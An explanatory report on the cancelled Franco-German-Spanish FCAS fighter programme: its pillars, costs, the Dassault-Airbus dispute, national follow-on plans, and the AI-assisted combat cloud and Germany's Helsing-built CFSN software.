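# The Future Combat Air System (FCAS/SCAF) and Its AI-Enabled Combat Cloud

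## What was FCAS, and how much time and money was it meant to take?

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS; in French *Système de combat aérien du futur*, or SCAF) was a plan by France, Germany and Spain to equip their air forces for the years after about 2040. Its centrepiece was a new crewed fighter that would replace France's Rafale and the Eurofighters of Germany and Spain. Drones would fly alongside it. A data network called the combat cloud would link them all to other aircraft, ships, satellites and command posts, and artificial intelligence would help sort the information. President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched the project in 2017.

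The three countries never built the fighter. On 8 June 2026, France and Germany said they had agreed to abandon it. AFP's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040* (2026) attributed the decision to disagreements between Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, and France's Dassault Aviation.

As of December 2026, cooperation on data sharing continues in a reduced form. At a meeting on 17 July, the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) undertook to define a "European collaborative combat standard", an open architecture and common interfaces that would let European fighters and drones of different makes exchange information. The two governments set no date or budget for it. How much of the old programme this preserves is disputed. Airbus, which led the work on the combat cloud, maintains that development of the wider system continues as planned, though it also says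 the current contracts run out at the end of 2026. *The Restructuring of FCAS* (Archambault, 2026), a policy brief for the German Council on Foreign Relations, called talk of continuing parts of the joint programme "illusory", because any further work would need new objectives and possibly new teams. The brief was written two weeks before the July meeting, but the outcome fits its view better than Airbus's, since the governments committed to defining a standard, which is much less than developing a weapon system.

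### FCAS and the NGWS

Much of the confusion about the project comes from its names. Archambault explains that, strictly, FCAS meant the national programmes, each country's own design for its future air force. The New Generation Weapon System (NGWS) was the part the three countries would develop together and then fit into those designs. Press reports often use "FCAS" to mean only the joint fighter. That is how the project could collapse in June 2026 while its name survived, as Tran (2026) reported in *From Fighter to Cloud*.

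In a 2024 question to their government, German opposition deputies listed the Eurofighter, the A400M transport aircraft, satellites and the planned Eurodrone among the systems that Germany would connect to the NGWS. In its reply, in the Bundestag's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Projekt Future Combat Air System* (2024), the government added that the American F-35A, which Germany had ordered, would complement the NGWS within FCAS. France alone was responsible for the nuclear-armed version of the new fighter and its connection to the ASN4G nuclear missile, but the shared basic aircraft had to accommodate both.

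The NGWS had three visible components. The first was the New Generation Fighter (NGF). In June 2023 the three air force chiefs signed a joint paper on how they expected to fight with it, and the French air force's FCAS director, General Jean-Luc Moritz, described the aircraft to the press as a "command fighter". *FCAS air chiefs rally around 'collaborative' air combat concept* (Machi, 2023) reported that he meant an aircraft able to fight by itself, control drones and command other combat aircraft. Its crew would manage part of the battle from the cockpit with help from AI and data links, and the aircraft still had to survive combat like any other fighter.

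The drones, or remote carriers, would fly in swarms and teams so that an enemy could not easily predict what they would do. German plans distinguished a larger type, roughly in the class of a "wingman" aircraft, from smaller ones closer in size to missiles. Airbus also envisaged launching remote carriers from transport aircraft such as the A400M. The combat cloud would connect all these systems. Moritz considered it the programme's main challenge because it had to withstand jamming and keep working when any single link failed.

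### Seven pillars and a common plan

The partners divided the NGWS into seven work areas, or pillars, each with its own lead company. The table is based on European Security & Defence's list of contractors for the last phase the programme reached.

| Pillar | Lead | Main partners |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation Fighter | Dassault Aviation (France) | Airbus (Germany and Spain) |
| Engine | Eumet, a 50/50 joint venture of Safran (France) and MTU Aero Engines (Germany) | ITP Aero (Spain) |
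| Remote carriers | Airbus (Germany) | MBDA (France), Satnus (Spain) |
| Combat cloud | Airbus (Germany) | Thales (France), Indra (Spain) |
| Simulation | Airbus, Dassault Aviation and Indra jointly | none |
| Sensors | Indra (Spain) | Thales (France), FCMS (Germany) |
| Stealth | Airbus (Spain) | Dassault Aviation (France), Airbus (Germany) |

Airbus, through its German and Spanish branches, led three pillars and had a part in two more. Dassault was the sole leader of only one, though it was the most important one. The companies split the work further within some pillars. MTU took the front of the engine and Safran the rear, while MBDA took the lighter remote carriers and Airbus the heavier ones.

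So that the work of the seven separate teams would fit together, the programme had a common plan, Item Zero, which was to set the aims and specifications of the whole NGWS and define the interfaces between pillars. Airbus, Dassault and Indra, which were also their countries' coordinators, were mainly responsible for drawing it up, but they never agreed on it. According to the German deputies, who cited the country's aerospace industry association, the companies were supposed to decide jointly and pass anything they could not resolve to the governments.

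A second safeguard was the rule that all pillars should move from one phase to the next at the same time. This made engineering sense, because early work on an engine or a sensor needs only a general idea of the aircraft that will carry it, whereas building a demonstrator (a trial version that proves the technology before the service version is designed) requires much closer knowledge of the airframe. But the German deputies pointed out in 2024 that the pillars' contracts ran for different lengths of time, while the next phase would start for all of them more or less together, so some companies faced a gap without orders. The government answered that it was trying to synchronise the contracts in the negotiations. The larger problem was that no pillar could advance without an agreed fighter or an agreed Item Zero. Archambault found that the engine, sensor and combat cloud teams, which had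 worked together fairly well, stopped along with the rest.

### From launch to Phase 1B

On 13 July 2017, France and Germany made the political decision to develop FCAS, with responsibilities divided equally under French leadership. Spain joined in 2019. The three countries' defence ministers signed a letter of intent in Brussels on 14 February that year, and a framework arrangement followed on 17 June.

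Bringing in Spanish industry took longer. In *Airbus Spain named national lead for New Generation Fighter*, Jennings quoted Airbus on a ten-month process that ended only when its Spanish branch signed up for the fighter. This may be why Machi dates Spain's entry as an equal partner to 2020. Companies that had split the work between two countries now had to divide it equally among three. The engine makers never fully did so. Safran and MTU kept ownership of their joint venture, and ITP Aero became a "main partner" without a share in it. Belgium later joined as an observer, which changed neither the costs nor the division of work. The four countries confirmed that status in June 2024.

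The programme proper began with a joint concept study, which the partners finished around 2021. Archambault treats this study and Phase 1A as the same step. The companies described Phase 1A more practically, as research that identified the key technologies and started work on the demonstrators.

Phase 1B came next, after considerable political effort. Committees of the German parliament approved the agreement between the three states on 23 June 2021, according to the Bundestag's *Einigung in den Verhandlungen zu FCAS*. The agreement covered Phases 1B and 2, but the committees attached conditions, and the government could not exercise the option for Phase 2 without going back to parliament. The companies then argued over working practices until the French and German governments pressed them into a compromise in 2022. In December of that year, the French procurement agency awarded the Phase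 1B contract on behalf of all three countries. The contract, worth €3.2 billion over about three and a half years according to the joint company statement in Aero-Mag, paid for maturing technologies and developing the demonstrators.

Phase 2, which never began, was meant to build and fly the demonstrators, including a fighter, one larger drone and several smaller ones. In mid-2024 the three governments were still working out the criteria they would use a year later to decide whether to go ahead. These covered performance, potential for innovation, governance and ambition.

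### Dates that moved and one that did not

In 2018, French planners hoped to finance a demonstrator by around 2022 and fly it by 2026, according to FW MAG's *Dassault’s Summer Pivot*. When Airbus Spain joined the fighter pillar, the partners still expected test flights to begin in the second half of 2026. The date then slipped to 2027 and again to 2029, according to Jennings in *Partner governments reaffirm commitment to NGWS element of FCAS/SCAF*. When the companies announced the Phase 1B contract, they gave a range of 2028–2029. The programme never reached the phase in which they would have built the demonstrators, so none of these dates was met.

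The planned date for entry into service, by contrast, stayed at 2040 throughout. The German government still described it as unchanged in July 2024. This is a little hard to believe, because the gap between the demonstrator's first flight and entry into service had shrunk from fourteen years in the original plan to eleven by 2023, with no obvious reason why the later work should have become quicker. Part of the explanation may be that the system was due to arrive in stages. Airbus describes a gradual introduction, and the early steps did not need the new fighter. Pilots would get a better picture of their surroundings in the late 2020s, upgraded fighters such as the Eurofighter would begin flying with drones in the early 2030s, and the complete system would follow by 2040.

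France has kept the 2040 target even without its partners. The junior defence minister, Alice Rufo, told parliament in June 2026, in answer to the deputy Thillaye (*Europe de la défense*), that the country must have a new combat air system by then that can carry its airborne nuclear weapons. Archambault thinks even a first operational capability by 2040 is close to impossible.

### What the money figures count

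Sums between €2.5 billion and €100 billion circulate for FCAS, and they measure quite different things.

The firmest cost figure is the €3.2 billion for Phase 1B, which the governments committed by contract. European Security & Defence mistakenly printed it in pounds; *European Fighter Decisions* (Tran, 2022) also gives it in euros. Germany's government said in 2024 that work and funding in this phase were split equally, so each country's share was a little under €1.1 billion.

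Before Spain's entry reshaped the programme, France and Germany planned to spend an initial €4 billion on development by 2025, with Germany paying about half, according to Shephard Media's *Germany adds AI backbone to FCAS next-generation fighter jet*. Defense-Aerospace's *Contract Award for the Next Phase of the NGWS/FCAS Project* reported plans for a Phase 2 contract of roughly €5 billion, running from 2026 to 2030, but the partners never signed it.

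Most accounts put the cost of the whole of FCAS at €100 billion, a rough estimate that is better read as an indication of scale than as a budget. When asked for the total cost in 2024, the German government replied that it could not yet make a valid estimate. Phases 1B and 2 together would have cost about €8.2 billion, roughly a twelfth of the €100 billion, so most of the spending would still have been ahead in 2030 even if everything had gone to plan.

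On 4 March 2026, Dassault's executive chairman, Eric Trappier, said a new fighter would cost less than €50 billion. His estimate covers only the aircraft, while the €100 billion figure also has to cover the drones, the combat cloud and the rest of the system. He gave the estimate during the dispute over who would lead the work, a role Dassault wanted.

Two days after the cancellation, the French defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, told parliament: "Eight years of commitment, 2.5 billion in investment." Unlike the estimates, this figure refers to money already invested, but it is unclear whether she meant investment by all three countries or only by France. If she meant all three, the sum is smaller than the Phase 1B contract alone, which is possible if much of that contract was still unpaid. If she meant France, it is more than twice the French share of Phase 1B and must include a lot of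 other work. She then said that almost all of the investment would help France to go on developing a fighter through 2040, which perhaps suggests that she meant French investment.

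## Why was the joint fighter cancelled?

France and Germany gave up the fighter because Dassault and Airbus could not agree on who would control its design, and neither government could resolve the dispute. The two air forces also wanted different aircraft, and had since the programme began. Analysts still disagree about which problem contributed more to the cancellation, a question that matters now that Germany is looking for new partners.

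### Halves, thirds and the right to decide

The 2017 agreement split the work equally between France and Germany. When Spain joined, each country's share became a third. Dassault's share of the fighter fell from half to a third, while Airbus's rose to two thirds because its German and Spanish branches did their countries' work. Dassault was still the lead company, but Airbus had twice as much of the work.

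Trappier complained that this put Dassault in a minority on its own project. Archambault recounts that Trappier described Airbus and Dassault as competitors that politicians had made work together against their nature. He preferred a "best athlete" model, in which Dassault would choose the subcontractors, divide the work according to need and lead the whole pillar. He claimed that with this authority, Dassault could deliver a better and cheaper aircraft on schedule.

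According to Tran, Airbus's defence division accepted Dassault as prime contractor, with overall responsibility for the aircraft, but asked for "interdependency", meaning that the companies would share technology and management as well as work, in a way that reflected Airbus's units in both Germany and Spain. Dassault wanted Airbus as a subcontractor. The choice would have mattered for decades, because a company that helps to design a fighter also learns how to repair and modify it. ICDS's *The FCAS Collapse and Europe's Enduring Coordination Problem* (2026), a commentary from an Estonian think tank, treated this as the main issue. Dassault could develop a jet by itself and opposed sharing its know-how with a competitor, while Germans feared that they would depend on a foreign company to maintain an aircraft they had helped to develop.

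Two figures have circulated for the share of work Dassault wanted, 80% and 51%, and the second is more reliable. In spring 2025, Dassault reportedly demanded 80% of the work. The company denies this, but Archambault found that the reports strengthened a belief in Germany that Dassault had never accepted an equal three-way split. Tran reports that Dassault requested 51% of Phase 2, the demonstrator phase, in response to Airbus's two-thirds share.

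The 51% request would have given Dassault roughly the half that France had in the 2017 bargain, leaving Germany and Spain with 24.5% each if they had divided the remainder evenly. With the same even split, an 80% share would have left them 10% each and reduced them to minor suppliers.

Even a 51% share might not have solved the problem. Archambault calls the complaint about being in a minority a "fig leaf", because Dassault, Airbus Germany and Airbus Spain all had to agree before anything could happen, so neither Airbus nor Dassault could overrule the other. A larger share of the work would have helped only if it had come with the right to decide. The companies could not use Item Zero to break the tie because they were deadlocked over that too.

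### Two air forces with different needs

France wanted a successor to the Rafale, which carries part of the country's nuclear arsenal and flies from the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle. The new fighter had to do both. Germany mainly wanted a conventionally armed, land-based aircraft, according to Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026). In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the two roles were fundamentally incompatible.

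France pointed out that it had made both requirements known in 2017, and French experts told Archambault that any secrecy around the nuclear version would affect only the national parts of the work. This response addresses the concern about secrecy better than the one about design, because the shared airframe still had to suit both roles.

France also meant the fighter to replace its remaining Mirage 2000 ground-attack aircraft, and stealth was not necessarily a priority for France. Germany and Spain, by contrast, wanted better stealth and electronic warfare than the Eurofighter's, and strong air-to-air performance. Germany also had to fit the new fighter into a fleet in which F-35s would replace its Tornados.

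Tran notes that the three countries' chiefs of defence staff signed a High Level Common Operational Requirement Document, which a 2019 article presented as proof of a shared vision. But a general statement of what an air force wants to do leaves most of the design open. In September 2025, Trappier told a parliamentary commission that the partners had not agreed on the size of the aircraft, one of the most basic design decisions because it affects range, weapons load and whether the jet can operate from a carrier. Archambault lists size among the few points the governments did agree on during the dispute, but he judges that these agreements either broke down immediately or addressed the wrong issues.

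### From deadlock to Montenegro

The dispute that ended the fighter became public in 2025. Trappier said that Dassault was willing to build a "national FCAS". In Germany, the aerospace industry association, the Airbus works council and the trade union IG Metall demanded protection for German industry. In July, Sébastien Lecornu, then French defence minister, insisted that "Governments decide and industry executes." But several rounds of government negotiations failed, and several deadlines for saving the fighter passed without agreement.

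President Macron and Chancellor Merz spent months trying to bring the companies together. By then Merz's commitment was in doubt, as he had openly questioned whether the German air force still needed a new crewed fighter. In the first week of June 2026, the two leaders discussed the project on the sidelines of an EU-Western Balkans summit in Montenegro. Rinke (2026) reported on 8 June, in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, that according to two German officials the leaders had concluded there was no prospect of breaking the deadlock.

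The officials described a joint decision, but Tran describes a German withdrawal, as did the Financial Times, which Chatham House cites. The French president's office seemed to lean towards the second version, since its statement said Germany considered it "not possible to put further pressure on the companies concerned". The timing also suited Berlin better than Paris. According to media reports that Tran cites, Macron wanted more time to reshape the programme and save face, but Merz was due to open the Berlin air show on 10 June. There he presented the combat cloud as the next big Franco-German defence project. Keeping the name FCAS for what remained meant Macron did not have to declare the whole programme over.

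Spain played little part in the final talks, and Archambault suggests its government was content to stay out of them. The Spanish defence minister, Margarita Robles, still called the outcome "very worrying for Europe".

### Who or what was to blame?

German experts from politics and industry tend to blame Dassault rather than French companies in general. There is a precedent for this view, since France originally belonged to the group that developed the Eurofighter, but Dassault preferred to build its own fighter, the Rafale. The company also had less to gain from FCAS than its partners, because it believed it could build a fighter without them and would have had to share the income from exports. A French defence analyst quoted by Tran doubted that Dassault would have accepted Airbus as an equal even if Macron had asked it to. In July 2026 Trappier told the French Senate that he regretted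 the end of the programme, according to Public Sénat's *Avion de combat du futur* (2026). He may well have meant it, since he had wanted the programme to continue on different terms. But Dassault had never hidden those terms, and the governments knew its history when they made it the lead company.

Tran writes that Berlin withdrew after German industry, led by Airbus, had lobbied against working with Dassault. On 9 June, one day after the announcement, *Airbus-led alliance lobbies Germany on fighter jet project* (Hepher and Heine, 2026) reported that a group of eight companies had a position paper for the government. Such a paper takes time to write, so Airbus had presumably started preparing for the cancellation before it was announced. The lobbying probably helps to explain why Germany left when it did, but it is less convincing as the cause of the failure, because the fighter had already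 been stuck for at least a year.

Jean-Pierre Maulny, deputy director of the French think tank IRIS, traced the failure to the 2017 formula. In a research note that Tran quotes, he argued that the governments had combined a 50/50 split with French leadership without considering whether this could work. He believed they should have given Dassault a larger share of the fighter because it had more expertise. He thought a joint company might have given the two firms a common interest, but that Dassault would have rejected the idea and Airbus would have considered a takeover of Dassault.

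The engine pillar is a useful test of his argument because Safran and MTU also worked on a 50/50 basis and made reasonable progress after some early difficulties. An equal split therefore does not by itself make a project fail. Unlike their counterparts on the fighter, the engine makers agreed in advance who would do what. They divided the engine into a front and a rear part, and gave Safran the lead on design and integration and MTU the lead on services. They took this approach from earlier engine projects, such as the consortium that developed the Eurofighter's engine.

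Archambault gives two reasons why the engine makers accepted a joint venture, neither of which applied to Dassault. Joint ventures are normal in the engine industry, and the new engine had to be far more powerful than those of the Rafale and the Eurofighter, which presumably made each company value the other's help.

The comparison with the engine makers is limited because an airframe's design is much harder to divide into separate parts. The engine makers also never reached the demonstrator phase, which would have tested their arrangement more severely. Archambault suggests that the partners could still have allocated the fighter's maintenance and later upgrades at the outset, since these account for most of the spending. This would have directly addressed the German fear of dependence, but Dassault would have had to share the knowledge it wanted to protect.

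Archambault mostly blames the governments. They left basic questions about the aircraft open for years, and in 2022 they pushed the companies into Phase 1B without resolving the quarrel that had delayed it. If industry failed to execute, he writes, "it is in large part because governments failed to decide." Chatham House was less hopeful, concluding that governments have few ways to influence a company that prefers to work alone.

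The two views are compatible because the governments' options narrowed over time. In 2017 they could still choose the requirements, the lead company and the rules for settling disputes. By 2025 either company could block the other, and the governments could only apply pressure or cancel. This makes Archambault's explanation the most convincing of the four, although the joint fighter might have survived the same mistakes with a lead company more willing to share. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, seems to have reached a similar view of the structure. The day after the cancellation, he said, "We wouldn't set up a program in this way again" (Sprenger, 2026, *After FCAS demise, Germany’s options include ordering more F-35 warplanes*).

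### What the three countries are doing instead

France is going ahead alone, in two steps. It will first upgrade the Rafale to a new version, the F5, which is meant to fly with a combat drone. *Ça s'accélère grandement pour le futur Rafale F5 français* (Boero, 2026) reports that the French procurement agency awarded the first five contracts to Dassault, Safran, Thales and MBDA in September 2026. *After the Fighter, the Tank* (Tran, 2026) reports that the government has set aside €628 million for the F5 in 2027 and could launch the main work in December if parliament passes the budget. Earlier reports gave 2032 as the year the F5 would enter service, but in August Trappier gave 2033 or 2035 for what the press calls the "Super Rafale".

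The second step is a new French fighter, which would use some of the F5's technology. Lausson (2026) reported in *Successeur du Rafale* that the armed forces ministry will start the prototype phase in 2027 and development of the production aircraft in 2029. Renaud Bellais, a defence specialist at the Fondation Jean Jaurès, called the outcome a Pyrrhic victory for Dassault and France, because France lacks the funds to develop such an aircraft alone. Sweden and India are possible partners. But according to Boursorama's *Super Rafale* (2026), Trappier has said that Dassault does not develop aircraft jointly with foreign countries. He said it will instead offer them "cooperation", which sounds similar to the relationship Airbus refused.

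Germany has not decided how to pursue a new fighter. In June, a group of companies called Team Gen 6 (Airbus, Autoflug, Diehl Defence, Hensoldt, Liebherr, MBDA, MTU and Rohde & Schwarz) lobbied the government to choose a path before the end of 2026. They offered to lead the fighter's development, ideally with foreign partners, and a group of Spanish firms supports the effort. Pistorius has since given himself until the end of March 2027 to decide. He ruled out a purely German aircraft because German industry could not manage one alone, and named two options, according to dpa-AFX's *Pistorius* (2026).

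One option for Germany is to join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter for 2035. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised the idea with Merz on 8 October, and the German government agreed to explore it. GCAP is well ahead of anything Germany could start now, but its members have already divided the main work among their own companies. In November the Financial Times reported that Italy's defence minister opposed an equal role for Germany and would offer only observer status, which gives no role in the design. The Italian government replied that it supported German participation and saw observer status as a first step towards full membership. Linnemann (2026), in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, was not convinced by this reply. Pistorius wants to know whether German entry would delay the programme.

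Airbus could instead develop a fighter with European partners, most likely Sweden's Saab, for the early 2040s. An internal German defence ministry paper favoured this option, with Spain as the third country, because the three have similar military needs. It proposed a joint venture between Airbus and Saab and the use of Saab's Gripen E in the meantime. Linnemann (2026) cautioned in *Schweden oder Briten* that someone may have leaked the paper to strengthen Germany's bargaining position with the GCAP countries. Stockholm has made no firm commitment, and Airbus and Saab might not work together any better than Airbus and Dassault did. The analyst Sash Tusa told Tran that such a partnership might be unstable because Germany's economy is so much larger.

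Opinion in Germany is also divided. The works council at the Airbus site in Manching firmly rejects GCAP and wants a national project that foreign partners could join later, according to *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP* (Satam, 2026). Volker Mayer-Lay, the parliamentary rapporteur for the air force, favours Sweden and Spain as partners, possibly with Canada. In early December, Prior (2026) reported in *$87 Billion Defense Prize Hangs Over Germany's Next-Generation Fighter Jet Decision* that Ulrich Schlie, a political scientist at the University of Bonn, considers GCAP the best strategic choice but thinks Germany is "coming too late". The defence ministry has also raised the possibility of buying more F-35s to cover the years before a new aircraft arrives.

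Spain does not appear to have chosen for itself. Linnemann treats it as a certain participant if Germany opts for a new European project, but its place is much less clear if Germany joins GCAP. Airbus, which has fighter work to protect in Germany and Spain, will follow the two governments' lead on partners but wants a decision soon, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus Wants Decision Soon On Future Fighter Plan*.

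## How was the combat cloud meant to work, and what is left of it?

Airbus, Thales and Indra designed the combat cloud to give pilots and commanders a shared, constantly updated picture of a battle, with AI suggesting who should act. They never connected it to the joint fighter, because the programme stopped before anyone built a demonstrator. Since then, France and Germany have promised to define a common standard for sharing data, and Germany has begun developing its own software for a similar purpose.

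### An operating system for aircraft

Ignacio Rosell, who works on the combat cloud at Airbus, compares it to Android. Fighters, drones, warships, satellites and soldiers on the ground take the place of phones, and a communications network takes the place of 5G or Wi-Fi. A shared operating system connects to that network, and applications add abilities such as controlling drones from a crewed aircraft. Airbus planned to keep the operating system open so that other companies could write applications for it. It expected to sell some parts of the cloud as products and others, such as satellite connections, as a service.

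The combat cloud would differ from an office cloud, which usually keeps its data in distant data centres, because an aircraft in combat cannot rely on a connection to one. *Combat Cloud* (Dumont, 2026) reproduces an Airbus description of a decentralised network, and Airbus lists "edge computing", the processing of data close to the sensor that collects it, among the key technologies. Each aircraft would therefore process much of its data on board and send results instead of raw data. This would save capacity on the data links, and shorter transmissions are harder for an enemy to detect.

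Any platform could act as a sensor, an effector or a command post, according to Airbus' *A system of systems with the NGWS at its core*. A fighter pilot might take over command of part of a mission, for example. Satellites would carry data over long distances, and their operators could change the coverage in real time.

### From a drone's sensor to a pilot's decision

In this invented example, a remote carrier flying ahead of a fighter picks up radar signals from an unknown aircraft. The numbers are also invented, but the division of work between AI and pilot follows Airbus's description.

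The drone's software first classifies the signal by comparing it with a library of known radars. It might estimate an 80% chance that the signal comes from a certain type of enemy fighter. It then sends a short report with the likely type, the direction, the time and the degree of certainty. No person makes a decision at this point, although people have chosen what goes into the library and how certain the software must be before it raises an alarm.

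Next, the report has to reach the fighter. If the enemy is jamming the direct link, the network needs another path, perhaps through a second drone or a satellite. Software would have to find that path, since a pilot has no time to manage a network. If the new path is slow, the software would also have to choose which messages to send first, using priorities that commanders could set before the mission. An aircraft flying at 300 metres per second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, so the receiving software must estimate where the target has moved since the drone detected it.

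So far the drone has the target's direction but not its distance. A second drone has detected the same radar from another position, and the target should be roughly where the two lines of direction cross. Before combining the reports, the fusion software has to determine whether they refer to the same aircraft. Wrongly merging two aircraft would leave an enemy out of the picture, while treating one aircraft as two would add an enemy that doesn't exist.

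Further reports can make the position more precise. If two independent estimates have typical errors of 300 and 400 metres, the software can weight each by the inverse square of its error. The combined error σ is then given by 1/σ² = 1/300² + 1/400², so σ is 240 metres. This works only if the errors are independent. If the same report arrives by two routes and the software counts it twice, the position will seem more certain than it is. A network that sends data around jammed links has to guard against this in particular.

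The software then sends the result to those who need it. The fighter pilot might see one symbol with a probable identity, while a ship's air-defence crew receives a more exact track. AI also suggests actions. For example, it could compare the positions, fuel and weapons of nearby aircraft and recommend that a third drone move closer to identify the target with a camera before anyone fires.

In Airbus's design, the pilot would normally have to approve such a recommendation. When events move too fast for that, the pilot would only decide whether to veto it, and AI would automate the steps that follow. If a busy pilot does not respond, nothing happens in the normal mode, but the action goes ahead in the faster one. Airbus does not limit the faster mode to low-risk tasks such as moving a drone. Marc Paskowski, the head of the cloud pillar at Airbus, still promises "full control of a responsible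 human operator at all times". That is true in practice only if the pilot has enough time and information to use the veto.

### What the partners built and tested

Most of this sequence describes what the companies intended. The flights that would have connected a fighter and remote carriers to the cloud never took place, because they were part of Phase 2.

Airbus launched and operated a test version of a remote carrier from an A400M in flight, which it describes as a world first. The trial showed that a transport aircraft could release such a drone, but it did not test whether AI can combine reports from many aircraft or recommend sensible actions under jamming.

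The programme also had no substitute aircraft on which to test the cloud when the fighter fell behind. In 2024 the German government told the Bundestag that each pillar would test its technology on specially built demonstrators, and that the three countries would not use the Eurofighter for joint trials. The government was open only to using overlaps with the Eurofighter's own upgrade programme.

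Archambault explains that each main contractor on the cloud controlled its own package of work, which reduced conflict. Several of his interviewees worried that this arrangement could also limit technological development. The risk seems greater for a cloud than for a set of separate sensors, because a cloud is useful only if its parts work together.

How much of this work anyone can reuse depends partly on who has the rights to it. The partners had agreed that, except in sensitive areas, there would be no "black boxes", meaning technology that one company hides from the others. In August 2026, two deputies of the AfD, a German opposition party, asked the government which rights it now had to the programme's data, software and simulations. Zerbin and Nolte (2026) also asked which results Germany already held and which were still outstanding, in *Perspektiven und Zukunft des Future Combat Air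 System nach Beendigung des Teilprojekts*.

### Is the idea sound?

Two senior figures in French military aviation disagree about the cloud's value. Dumont reports that Dassault's Trappier considers it closer to vapour than to something an air force can use. Trappier thinks the real need is for command systems at every level that can deliver information to the effectors. General Jérôme Bellanger, chief of staff of the French Air and Space Force, regards the cloud as the biggest concrete achievement of FCAS and thinks the work could directly benefit the Rafale F5.

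Part of this disagreement is about words. Trappier's command systems would also need data links, a common picture and shared interfaces, which make up much of what Airbus calls a combat cloud. His scepticism is more persuasive about Airbus's broader promises. The company writes of "instantaneously" collecting and combining "massive amounts of data" from every connected platform, but gives no figures for delays, data rates or errors. Dassault also had a commercial reason to be sceptical, because it had no part in the cloud pillar and a fighter maker gains little from the idea that the network matters more than the aircraft.

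Bellanger's view fits Archambault's finding that cooperation on the cloud went fairly well. But the "achievement" consists mainly of designs and technology that the partners never tested on the aircraft they were developing. It may be the most useful thing left of FCAS and still not be close to an operational system.

In mid-July 2026, fourteen French and German researchers published an appeal in the French magazine *Challenges* to save the cloud. They included Élie Tenenbaum of the French institute Ifri and Claudia Major of the German Marshall Fund. They accepted that the joint fighter was lost, but argued that the outcome of air combat beyond visual range depends less on any single aircraft than on how well the network connects sensors to weapons. They said France and Germany should therefore build a shared digital architecture and certify different fighters, drones and munitions to work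 with it.

Archambault had already given a reason to doubt that the existing work could simply continue. Because the programme put so much emphasis on making everything work together, he considered progress without agreement on all its components "inconceivable".

The researchers' proposal avoids part of this problem, since an aircraft would need only to meet a common specification and the partners would not have to agree on a single fighter. They would still have to agree on who writes the specification, who certifies the aircraft and who pays. Archambault's objection therefore applies most strongly to continuing the old contracts.

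### What France and Germany promised in July

On 17 July, the two governments adopted something close to the researchers' idea in principle. The Franco-German Defence and Security Council agreed to define a collaborative combat standard that would cover all European air systems. The two countries will work on the open architecture and shared interfaces and explore common technical solutions for exchanging information, but they did not commit to building or buying any such solutions.

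In the example above, such a standard might define how a German drone reports a target's position, the time it detected the target and how certain the detection is, so that a French Rafale can read the message. This would be useful even if the two countries never bought the same aircraft again. But it would not ensure that their fusion software produced the same results from the data, or that either country was willing to share everything its sensors collected.

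Besides setting no date or budget in the agreement, the governments named no company to lead the work and gave Spain no role, although the Spanish company Indra had been a main partner in the cloud pillar. They did not promise that their next aircraft would comply with the standard or say how it would relate to Germany's national project. At the same meeting, they were more specific about their joint tank project, agreeing to take a system for collaborative combat as far as a proof of concept.

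They also agreed to examine a "European sovereign digital backbone" that could draw on AI and cloud technology from both countries, including the French system ARCADIA. The two countries' armaments chiefs will discuss cooperation on military equipment in a new regular dialogue, which could settle some of the open questions about the standard.

On the eve of the meeting, Dumont expected the combat cloud to be left off the agenda, citing a report based on a source in the French president's office. He also predicted that the leaders would make no binding decision on its architecture, management or timetable. He was too pessimistic about the agenda, since the standard overlaps with much of the combat cloud, but he was largely right about the lack of binding decisions.

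### Germany's own project

Germany began planning an alternative before the joint fighter was cancelled. According to Dumont, the German military procurement office, BAAINBw, presented a plan in November 2025 centred on the Combat Fighter System Nucleus (CFSN), a project for combat-cloud software and combat drones. A German official responsible for FCAS later called CFSN its successor. The wider German plan includes about 400 heavy combat drones, with deliveries from 2029, and at least one production line in Germany.

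The main contractor is Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021 that makes strike drones and has flown a Saab fighter under AI control. Reports differ on how it got the work and how much the work is worth. The Next Web's *Germany wants Helsing to build the brain of its next air war* (2026) reported at the end of June, citing documents seen by Politico, that the defence ministry was preparing a €580 million contract for Helsing. The ministry had considered four possible main contractors, including Airbus, MBDA Germany and Diehl, and concluded that only Helsing had supplied all the required evidence. It planned to use a national-security exemption from the normal EU tender rules.

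Dumont instead describes a €580 million tender in July, open only to German companies, and names Helsing, MBDA Germany, Rohde & Schwarz and Hensoldt. The earlier account is more convincing because it explains how the ministry chose Helsing and lists the other three companies as Helsing's subcontractors, along with Grob, an aircraft maker that Helsing owns.

The amount is less certain. The Bundestag's *2. Änderungs-/Ergänzungsmitteilung* (2026), an addition to the budget committee's agenda for 8 July, lists a contract for "stage 1" of CFSN. The committee approved the project that month at more than €220 million, according to CPM Defence Network's *Softwarekern* (2026), which credits the procurement office's press centre. The €580 million most likely also includes a second stage, which the ministry planned for 2027, but this is an inference. The leaked documents suggested that the ministry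 would not seek another vote for that stage, although the committee normally has to approve defence contracts above €25 million.

Helsing presumably received the contract between the committee's approval in July and 4 November, when BAAINBw announced that it had received the first software. The first stage also includes two experimental uncrewed combat aircraft, called BALU, and two ground control stations. Germany would reimburse Helsing's costs up to a ceiling instead of paying a fixed price for a finished product. This is common in experimental work, because neither side can estimate the cost reliably, but it leaves the state with more of the financial risk.

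The committee's agenda still lists CFSN as a development project within the NGWS. This may be for budgeting reasons, but it makes it harder to understand how the two are related. In August, Zerbin and Nolte asked the government whether CFSN would become part of FCAS or replace it, and how many stages it would have.

### Who controls the software?

Helsing handed over the source code of the Mission Operating System Bundeswehr (MissionOSBw), the software at the centre of CFSN. Companies can add modules to this common base, for example to process radar data or fly a drone autonomously. They should be able to develop, test and replace a module without rebuilding the whole system. The design is close to Rosell's idea of an operating system with applications, except that the German state holds the code.

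The official term is "government open source". CPM Defence Network reports that the federal government holds the code, and that BAAINBw and the armed forces may use, change and develop it for future weapons. The term does not mean that Helsing has made the code public. If Helsing raised its prices or left the project, Germany could in principle give the code to another company. With only the finished program, Germany would have depended on Helsing for every significant change.

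In practice, some dependence will remain. Helsing's engineers know the code best, and another company would need time to learn it. The state's ownership of the base software also does not automatically cover every module companies add later. According to The Next Web, German officials saw a contradiction in giving one company the job of creating an architecture that was not supposed to depend on a single supplier.

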